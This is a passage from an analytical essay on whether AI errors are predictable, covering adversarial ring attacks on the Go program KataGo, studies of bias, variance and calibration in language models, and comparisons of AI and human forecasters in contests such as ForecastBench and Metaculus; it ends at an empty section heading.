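In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using handwritten positions that contained rings to start a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained that adversary further, and the new version won 65% of games against the strongest network of December 2023, at 4,096 visits. The developers added examples of this attack to the training. Another version of the adversary then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, at 65,536 visits.

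A different adversary found a flaw unrelated to rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where the rule against repeating a position kept KataGo from capturing a stone in return. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, calls this gift inexplicable. The "gift" attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

Tseng and colleagues also tried alternating attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, usually in more than 95% of games, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. An adversary that had not taken part in the earlier rounds won 81% at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's training compute. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence made KataGo harder to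 beat.

Tseng and colleagues used their third defence to test an explanation from KataGo's developer. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, so it might rely on a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that rule might fail on large rings. They therefore trained a program built on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players, but an adversary using rings still won 78% of games against it. The researchers now suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that exploits its rings, though they did not test this.

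The later ring attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences seem subtle to people, and a person who can defend against one version can defend against the others about as easily, but KataGo's network doesn't seem to generalize between them. So although machines found the new versions, someone who understood the first could have guessed what kind of position would fool the retrained program. A human expert also carried out several of the new attacks.

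The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026. They may well resist the 2024 attacks, since each round of training stopped the attacks it included. But that history gives little reason to expect them to resist an adversary trained specifically against them.

### Ordinary games and chosen positions

KataGo can have this flaw and still be vastly superhuman in ordinary games, because dangerous rings rarely occur in them. Suppose KataGo misjudges a ring in one position in 10,000, giving itself a 99% chance of winning when it is certain to lose. These errors add only 0.0001 × 0.99², or about 0.0001, to its average Brier score, so training on ordinary games does almost nothing to correct them. The multicalibration theorem also gives little protection against errors in such rare cases.

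An opponent who knows how to build a ring of stones can make one appear in most games. Against such an opponent, the Go program KataGo's average error becomes enormous, even though it evaluates each position the same way as before. Its record in ordinary games is therefore a very poor guide to how it will do against such an opponent. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be a favourable case for closing the gap between the two, because training against an opponent should push a program to find its own weaknesses.

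People can also beat KataGo without foreseeing its errors, if they start with a large enough advantage. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributes the win to avoiding fights and playing for territory. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), puts the two stones at about 17 points. Shin used a long standard opening sequence to reduce the open space in which KataGo could catch up. He had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

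PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Pelrine. Pelrine gave KataGo a large head start and beat it by exploiting a known misjudgement. Shin, by contrast, took a head start and protected it.

羊城晚报 also reports that when a Go program starts a fight or leaves an unsettled group alone, its human opponent is almost sure the program has an answer ready. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend showing Carlsen the same respect. This respect is usually wise in an ordinary game, but it may have helped hide KataGo's flaw, because a professional who saw KataGo leave a ring undefended had good reason to assume the ring was safe.

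### Whether a general reasoner would have the same problem

A novice can easily learn from a short explanation how to defend a ring, but KataGo can't use explanations. It needs examples, and even many examples did not teach it to handle other kinds of rings. It also doesn't learn from its defeats as it plays, so the same trick can work game after game. A defender of Yudkowsky's claim can reply that a superintelligence would differ in both respects, because it could read Wang and colleagues' paper, recognize the problem and count the empty points around every ring from then on.

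This is a good reply for flaws that people have already found and described, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's precedent. If game programs are too narrow for their foreseeable errors to count against the claim, then people's failure to foresee other errors doesn't support it either.

We can be less confident that a general reasoner would notice such a flaw by itself. KataGo's search provides some check on the moves its network suggests by exploring what follows them. But the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so it can repeat the network's mistake. This is probably why even ten million visits were not enough. A general reasoner could check in other ways, such as by working through the rules step by step, but it would need some reason to distrust its judgement of that particular position.

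A superintelligence could also search for its own flaws by training adversaries against itself. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, and a newly trained adversary could still beat the program. A superintelligence might search far more efficiently. Tseng and colleagues also propose defences that update a program while an adversary is still learning to beat it. These would stop an attacker from repeating the same trick, but would help less against someone who had practised on a private copy and needed to win only once.

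## Experiments on language models: whether errors become less systematic as capability grows

Language models can answer questions on almost any subject, so they are much closer to a general reasoner than KataGo is. If Yudkowsky is right, errors that people can foresee should become rarer as these models improve. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on this, although most used models released between 2022 and 2025, several generations behind the best models of late 2026.

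### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, because it chooses its words partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to separate the mistakes a model keeps making from those that vary between attempts. Suppose T is the true answer to a question and x is the model's answer on one attempt. Over many attempts, the average squared error is

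E[(x − T)²] = (E[x] − T)² + E[(x − E[x])²]

The first term on the right is the squared bias, where bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the truth. The second is the variance of the answers. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

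When most of a model's error is variance, its individual errors are hard to predict, but this alone doesn't show that the model is accurate. Suppose one model overestimates a quantity by 10 every time. Its mean squared error is 100, all of it bias. A second model is 20 too high half the time and 20 too low the other half, at random. Its mean squared error is 400, all of it variance, and nobody can predict whether its next answer will be too high or too low.

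This kind of unpredictability is also easy to remove by repeating the question. If someone asks the erratic model the same question ten times, the responses will almost certainly include two different answers, 40 apart. The person can guess that the truth lies halfway between them, and so can tell whether any single answer is too high or too low. The erratic model is therefore efficient only relative to a person who hears just one answer.

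Hägele and colleagues tried this kind of correction on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They collected 320 answers to each question in GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, and the bias didn't change. Averaging 16 answers from the erratic model would likewise cut its mean squared error from 400 to 25.

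Bias in this sense is not always predictable either. If a model picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times out of 30, its error is pure bias, but only someone who knows some chemistry could have predicted it, and repeating the question would not help someone who doesn't.

Besides GPQA, the main experiments used MMLU (a broad test of general knowledge), SWE-bench (in which models repair real software), and a set of questions about AI safety. Hägele and colleagues gave these tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, and usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned about a question, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

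The pattern also appeared within single questions, so it does not seem to arise only because models tend to reason longer about harder ones. On GPQA and SWE-bench, longer-than-usual attempts had a substantially higher share of variance than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy. Hägele and colleagues suggest that small random deviations accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them, but they did not test this. When they deliberately let the models reason for longer, accuracy improved and the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore often be a sign that a model is uncertain, rather than the cause of its scattered answers.

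On pass-or-fail tasks such as SWE-bench, the measure also automatically rises as a model gets better at a test, so the model counts as more "incoherent" on it. This is because the share of variance in the error on a single test equals the pass rate. If a model's code passes a test in 90% of attempts, the squared error is 0.1, of which 0.09, or 90%, is variance. If it passes in 10% of attempts, the error is 0.9 and the variance is again 0.09, or 10% of the error.

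### Biases that shrink with scale

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Larger models did better on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their errors on easy questions were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance made up a growing share of the error as models got larger, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on hard ones.

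A larger model can be less erratic than a smaller one even when variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose the squared bias falls from 60 to 10 and the variance from 40 to 20 as the model grows. The total error falls from 100 to 30, but the share of variance rises from 40% to 67%. The larger model is more accurate and steadier, but it scores as more incoherent because the measure is based on that share.

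Hägele and colleagues got a clearer result from a more artificial experiment, in which they trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The networks learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to follow a long path there reliably.

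These results partly support Yudkowsky, since the systematic part of the error shrinks as models grow. But it shrinks gradually, and Hägele and colleagues describe the trends with power laws, under which an error keeps getting smaller but never reaches zero. The results for easy questions are somewhat at odds with his view, because the few errors that large models still made on them were more systematic than those of small models.

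Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested language models for biases that psychologists have found in people. They asked each of twelve models from 2022 to 2024 ten questions about beliefs, repeating each question 100 times. The questions covered mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails after a run of heads) and base rate neglect (ignoring how common something is). Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did so on eight each, and Llama 3 70B on five.

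Psychologists have published these questions and their answers many times, so the larger models may simply have memorized more of the literature. That would still count as correcting a known bias, but it would be little evidence about how larger models handle biases that nobody has described.

A forecasting experiment avoids this problem, because Bini and colleagues generated new data for it. Each series of numbers followed the rule

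next value = ρ × latest value + random noise

Here ρ, the persistence, is a number between 0 and 1. The models saw a chart of 40 values and had to forecast later ones. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. A forecaster who behaves as if ρ were 0.5 will forecast 25, which is 15 too high on average. After a value of −50, the same forecaster will be 15 too low on average. These errors cancel out over a long series, but anyone who knows the rule can predict the direction of each one.

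Like people, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made forecasts that implied too much persistence, especially when the true persistence was low. The persistence implied by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro's forecasts of the next value was close to the truth. Bini and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. General ability alone doesn't explain it, since GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on MMLU (88.7 against 86.5) but was worse at these forecasts.

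### Biases that persist

The same three large models did show the human bias when they forecast five steps ahead. Their forecasts again implied too much persistence, and the gap was largest when the true persistence was low. People's long-term forecasts are also more biased than their short-term ones.

This bias may look larger than it is, because Bini and colleagues calculate the implied persistence by taking a fifth root. When ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast for five steps ahead is almost exactly zero. If a model forecasts 0.5, or 1% of the latest value, its error is tiny compared with the noise, which had a standard deviation of 20. But the fifth root of 1% is about 0.4, so the implied persistence would be twice the true value. The direction of the error is still predictable, though correcting it might improve the forecast very little.

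When Bini and colleagues told the large models the form of the rule behind the series, even the models' forecasts of the next value became biased in the same direction as people's. Giving people the same information does not have this effect.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models can foresee their own revisions, which an ideal reasoner can't do. They used GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4, all from 2024 or 2025. The models reasoned about questions from forecasting sites, about opinions posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and about whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted the line

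Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε

where b is the belief before a step, Δb is the change in belief and ε is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score.

The martingale property requires the average change to be zero whatever the starting belief, so the line must be flat. Suppose the slope is 0.1 and the intercept β₀ is −0.05. A belief of 80% will then rise by three percentage points on average, and a belief of 20% will fall by three. Anyone who hears the 80% can predict the rise, and an ideal reasoner would have said 83% in the first place. A negative slope violates the property too, because strong beliefs then predictably weaken. But a slope of zero does not prove that a reasoner is rational. If every belief rose by ten percentage points, the slope would be zero but the revisions would be perfectly predictable.

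He and colleagues tested six models on three subjects with three kinds of instruction, making 54 combinations. When the models used chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out their thoughts before answering, the slope was positive in 51 of these and differed significantly from zero in 48. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the conference papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. At 0.037, the gap between a model's high and low beliefs widens by about 4% per step, or 20% over five steps. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the average.

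When models debated a copy of themselves on forecasting questions, none of the 18 combinations had a significant slope. But the estimated slopes ranged from −0.09 to 0.06, so the test may have been too imprecise to detect slopes as small as those for chain-of-thought reasoning. On the conference papers, debate often produced larger slopes than chain-of-thought reasoning did.

A positive slope shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Reasoning may have pushed the models further towards whatever they already believed, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Or their first answers may have been too cautious, and further reasoning may have rightly moved them towards 0 or 1. The ratings could also be misleading. Early steps often list considerations while later ones state a conclusion, so a judge might rate the later text as more confident even if the model's answer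 would have been the same throughout. He and colleagues found that human judges and other models largely agreed with GPT-4o's ratings, but all of them could share this tendency.

In forecasting, combinations with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores, which favours entrenchment as the explanation. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a score of 0.25. On the fitted line, the score was slightly better than this at a slope of zero and worse at a slope of 0.04. He and colleagues could not show the same link for the conference papers, perhaps because acceptance depends partly on luck.

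It is hard to say whether better models have smaller slopes. DeepSeek built R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason. With chain-of-thought reasoning, R1's slope was closer to zero than V3's in all nine comparisons, often by about half. That is encouraging, but it is only one pair of models. Llama 4 Maverick is larger than Llama 4 Scout. Its slopes were smaller than Scout's in all three subjects without special instructions, but larger in two of the three when both models were told to think critically.

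Longer reasoning can make answers worse. This is an example of inverse scaling, in which more of something that usually helps, such as size or thinking time, reduces performance. Hägele and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that found this effect with longer reasoning, including *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which some of them co-wrote. They point out that these studies did not distinguish systematic errors from inconsistent ones. We therefore can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone whether people could have predicted which way the answers would be wrong.

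Hägele and colleagues also cite evidence that models make increasingly similar mistakes as they grow larger and more capable. One study they cite is *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). The trading experiment by Ross, So and colleagues also supported this.

Shared errors limit what anyone can gain by comparing models, as in a market of similar AI traders. But they also make each model easier to audit, because one model's errors help predict another's. Suppose two models each miss 10% of questions, and each misses half of the questions the other misses. Someone who finds that the first model missed a question should then estimate a 50% chance that the second missed it too, up from 10%, even without seeing its answer.

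### Biases that later training adds

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where the correct answer was also the one the developers wanted. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will come to account for most of a model's errors as its other errors disappear. More capability would not remove this bias, because the model would only get better at earning the reward.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared the calibration of models before and after this later training.

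To measure a model's confidence, the researchers asked it the same question 50 times and grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "1945" and "It ended in 1945". The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If the model is calibrated, then among questions where the largest group contains 70% of the answers, that group is right 70% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues expected base models to be calibrated because an overconfident or underconfident model could lower its loss by adjusting its confidence. Minimizing loss usually leads to multicalibration for much the same reason. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. Their expectation also depends on the plausible assumption that real training finds all the easy adjustments.

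However, a model writes one word at a time, so it has to start making the adjustment with its first word. It can do this only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is realistic for a question about a date, but not for a long calculation the model has yet to do. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for models that reason first or that were later trained with a different goal.

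More than 650 experiments largely confirmed these predictions. The models came from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They answered two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Size made no significant difference, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well. Earlier studies had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such improvement with their measure.

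So this kind of calibration does not require great capability. A tiny model, like the forecaster who says "70%" every morning, can have the right amount of confidence and still be easy to correct. The theory also covers only questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold for a test of common misconceptions, where people who know better could predict the model's mistakes.

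Models trained further after pretraining were often miscalibrated, typically overconfident. The clearest comparison involved three versions of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, using the same loss as in pretraining, were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained to favour the preferred of two answers, was significantly miscalibrated. Unlike the pretraining loss, this kind of training does not reward calibrated probabilities.

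Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration in mathematics, but not always in the same direction. Base models became underconfident. A model might reach the correct answer in 60% of its attempts and spread the rest over many wrong answers, so its most common answer was almost always right. Anyone who knew this could raise the model's confidence from 60% to nearly 100%. Models with later training were underconfident on school problems but overconfident on a set of mostly competition problems, so a person who could tell the two apart could predict which way to correct the models' confidence.

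Bini and colleagues also asked the twelve models six questions about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble. On these questions, the larger and newer models were more like people and less rational by the standards of economics. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback is partly responsible. These answers are choices rather than estimates, so they bear more on instrumental efficiency than on epistemic efficiency.

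Bini and colleagues also tried to correct these biases. Telling the models to act as rational investors increased rational answers by only about four percentage points on the preference questions and three on the belief questions. When they gave the models a summary of research on these biases and told them to avoid them, on three of the preference questions, rational answers fell by about 29%. Yudkowsky's argument depends on an AI being able to correct a mistake once told about it, and these models, all from 2024 or earlier, evidently could not do so reliably. Newer models may well be better at it.

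The most recent evidence concerns how often models guess when they don't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has 3,000 factual questions that models may decline to answer (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In autumn 2026 this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test. That figure is not directly comparable with the other two, because the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

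GPT-6 Astra is capable enough to match Claude Fable 5.1's score on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Suppose a model answers 65% of questions correctly, gets 51% of the rest wrong and declines to answer the others. It is then wrong on about 18% of all questions, and about 22% of the answers it gives are false. If it got only 4% of the rest wrong, about 2% of its answers would be false. If the model states all its answers as plain facts, a reader can predict that it will sound too sure of them, even without knowing which ones are false.

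A model may guess only because its training rewarded guessing. When it introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. All but three of the models it tested then were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. A model trained under such grading resembles the AI that recommended extra hospital beds, because it leans in one direction on purpose, and a different scoring rule might remove the lean.

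The rate can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

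## Forecasting contests: whether people, prices or simple formulas can still correct AI predictions

Forecasting contests test epistemic efficiency fairly directly, because AI systems and people give probabilities for the same events, and their forecasts can later be checked against what happened. Most contests report who scored better, but an AI is efficient relative to the people in the contest only if adding their forecasts to its own doesn't improve its accuracy.

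An AI can score better than a person and still make errors that the person's forecasts could help correct. Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance to each of 100 events, and 80 of them happen, for a Brier score of 0.16. A person gives a 60% chance to half of the events and 50% to the rest, and gets a worse score of 0.215. But 90% of the events in the person's 60% group happen, compared with 70% in the 50% group. Anyone who knows this pattern can raise the AI's forecasts to 90% for the first group and lower them to 70% for the second, which improves its score to 0.15.

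Researchers usually run a simpler test, in which they mix the two forecasts in fixed proportions:

combined forecast = (1 − w) × AI's forecast + w × other forecast

They then look for the weight w, between 0 and 1, that gives the lowest Brier score. Write S for the AI's score, R for its rival's score and D for the average squared gap between their forecasts. Multiplying out the squares shows that the best weight is

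w = 1/2 + (S − R) / 2D

If this is below 0 or above 1, the best weight is 0 or 1 respectively. If the AI is efficient, the best weight on its rival is 0, so the rival's score must be worse than the AI's by at least D. A best weight of 0 doesn't prove that the AI is efficient, because combining the forecasts in fixed proportions can miss useful patterns. In the example, the best w is about 0.08, and using it improves the AI's score by less than 0.001.

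### The AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of test in *AIA Forecaster*, for a system they built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. The system mainly used o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Ten copies researched each question separately, and each gave a probability. A supervising model looked for disagreements between the copies and ran more searches to settle them. It replaced the average of the ten forecasts only if it was highly confident in its change. A fixed formula then moved the forecast further from 50%.

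The main test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, had answered the same questions in 2024. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The general public's median forecast scored 0.1451.

The events were already over when the system made its forecasts, so its searches could have revealed the answers. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked the answer. When they scored the system as if it had guessed 50% on the most suspicious questions, its score got worse by only 0.55%. They also tested it on prediction markets that were still open. On the first 64 questions to close, the system scored 0.100 and the market prices scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show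 which was more accurate.

Averaging a model's forecasts sometimes worked better than asking the model to weigh them up. On ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, a single forecast scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. A model that read all ten and combined them using its own judgement did worse than the average, at 0.1168, because it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor scored 0.1125, but it could also look up facts.

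### What a fixed correction reveals

Moving probabilities away from 50% by a fixed formula is called extremizing. The AIA Forecaster's formula turns a probability p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. Raising 1.5 to the power 1.73 gives odds of about 2.02, and the new forecast is 2.02/3.02, or about 0.67. In the same way, 0.40 becomes 0.33 and 0.90 becomes 0.98, while 0.50 stays where it is.

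On ForecastBench, this formula improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, so the uncorrected forecasts must have been too close to 50% on average. If they had been well calibrated, the formula would have worsened the expected score. For example, if events with a 60% forecast happen 60% of the time, changing the forecast to 67% worsens the expected score from 0.240 to 0.245.

Alur and colleagues took √3 from a 2022 paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining experts' forecasts, rather than fitting it to their own data. Anyone with a pocket calculator could have made the correction before the outcomes were known, so the uncorrected system was not efficient relative to a person with one.

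It is less clear that the model itself was too cautious, as Alur and colleagues think. They suspect that training on human feedback taught it to hedge. In one of their examples, the model gave a swimming world record an over 99% chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its forecast for the month from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. Some caution was reasonable, because that month included the Paris Olympics. In their other example, it gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month. The index had risen in about 61% of past months, so this looks like an ordinary forecast.

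Averaging can also make forecasts too cautious. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 60%, or odds of 1.5. Someone with both pieces would have odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a 69% chance, but the average of the two forecasts is 60%. If both people had found the same evidence, 60% would be right, and extremizing (moving the average further from 50%) would overshoot.

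Superforecasters' combined forecasts also improve with a similar correction. Their best value of a was 1.72, almost exactly √3, so a combined forecast can need this much extremizing even when no language model is hedging. The best value for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27, which turns 60% into about 72%. Ten copies of one model probably share more evidence than a group of people do, so averaging alone should make their combined forecast less overcautious than the superforecasters'. The higher value therefore suggests that the model hedges somewhat, although some of the difference could be chance. A cleaner test would find the best value for single forecasts, before any averaging.

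Either explanation means the system's uncorrected forecasts are predictably wrong. But if the cause is averaging, the error comes from how people combined the model's answers, and a better-designed system could remove it with the same model.

### When market prices add information

Alur and colleagues also looked for the best mix of the AIA Forecaster's forecasts and market prices. They used the ForecastBench questions from prediction platforms and their own harder set, MarketLiquid, which covers 322 actively traded markets at five dates each.

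| | ForecastBench market questions | MarketLiquid |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 76 | 1,610 |
| AIA Forecaster's Brier score | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Market price's Brier score | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Best weight on the AI | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Best weight on the price | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Brier score of the mix | 0.079 | 0.106 |

They scored the mix of the AI's forecast and the price on questions they hadn't used to choose the weights. On ForecastBench the mix scored slightly worse than the AI alone, so the price added nothing. On MarketLiquid the best mix gave the price two-thirds of the weight. If the AI forecast 60% and the price implied 75%, the best mix was about 70%, so anyone who could see the price could tell that the AI's forecast was about ten points too low. But the AI still got a third of the weight, so the price wasn't efficient relative to the AI either.

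The most likely reason for the difference is that the AI had already seen the prices on ForecastBench. It scored 0.085 on those questions without the price and 0.075 with it, and the comparison evidently used the forecasts made with the price. Adding a price to a forecast that already takes it into account can't help much. On MarketLiquid the AI seems to have worked without prices, since copying them would have lowered its score to 0.111.

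The ForecastBench prices were probably also weaker than MarketLiquid's. The AI did better than the ForecastBench prices even without seeing them. Some of them come from Manifold, where people bet play money, or from Metaculus, where people submit forecasts instead of trading, whereas MarketLiquid left out markets with little trading. The ForecastBench result is also very uncertain. With only 76 questions, the price's true weight could be anywhere from 0 to 0.58.

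### How far AI has caught up

Metaculus runs one of the few regular contests in which strong human forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals ("Pros") into one team forecast and those of the ten best AI systems ("bots") into another. Metaculus scores each team by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 61% and 50%.

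| Season | Pros' average lead per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The latest gap between the Pro and bot teams, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is far too small to show that either team is better. Individual Pros still tended to beat individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. The Pros' team also did better on 64% of the 99 spring questions, but the teams' scores were nearly equal because the bots tended to win by larger margins.

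AI systems have also started to win the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July 2026 that people had taken the top two places in the previous Cup and an AI third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows a bot leading the next Cup on 20 August. AI systems took the top two places when that Cup ended in September, the first win for an AI according to an October AFP report. A single Cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so luck matters a lot. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that enter bots, wrote a year before that article that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now considers them close.

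### The dispute over ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgement about unusual events. The institute warned that the margins of error overlapped considerably and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

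AI progress was faster than most forecasters had expected. In a survey published in February 2026, superforecasters' median guess was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Experts guessed 2030 and the public guessed 2033. Many of the superforecasters doubted that such a result would mean much.

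Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, criticised the announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment also objected that some questions meant to test judgement, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered largely from databases.

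The first objection matters even more for efficiency than for the ranking. The superforecasters and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them. That may be good enough to estimate who is more accurate, but checking whether a superforecaster's answer would improve an AI's answer requires both to have answered the same question. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public as of early December.

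Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. It cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* tested an AI on decisions about American interest rates. The AI only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was at one point below 90%. That one success is weak evidence that superforecasters are better, since an event with a 92% chance usually happens.

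An AI that copies a market price is efficient relative to people who know only that price. It also copies all the market's mistakes, so anyone who can correct the market can correct the AI.

### Whether anyone beat the price they saw

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) calculates in a forum post, *The Copier Line*, that copying this price would score 70.9 on a scale where always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The benchmark's own baseline models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy the price than to adjust it.

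Dominus examined 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better. The formula for w gives the price more than half the weight in the best mix for each of those 442 entries.

The significance tests use the price on the day the forecasts were due, although the post describes a comparison with the earlier price that the forecasters saw. The later price is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084), so the tests were harder than the post suggests, but systems with internet access might have looked up the later price. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than a copy of the earlier price. The other quarter did better, at least some of them probably by luck.

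The post's main figures fit the benchmark's published scores, with the superforecasters at 75.6 and Cassi at 76.6 on market questions, in line with the institute's ranking. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had reported 80.3 for the superforecasters. Their forecasts had not changed since, but their score fell because the scale depends on how hard the whole set of questions is, and the set had become harder.

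Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. Each result would be statistically significant by the usual test if judged alone, and Dominus thinks it fair to judge them this way because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That reason is convincing for the superforecasters. But the institute singled out Cassi because it topped the leaderboard, and the best of hundreds of entries has usually had some luck. Cassi's lead would be more convincing if it continued on new questions.

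### Errors in forecasts of scientific advances

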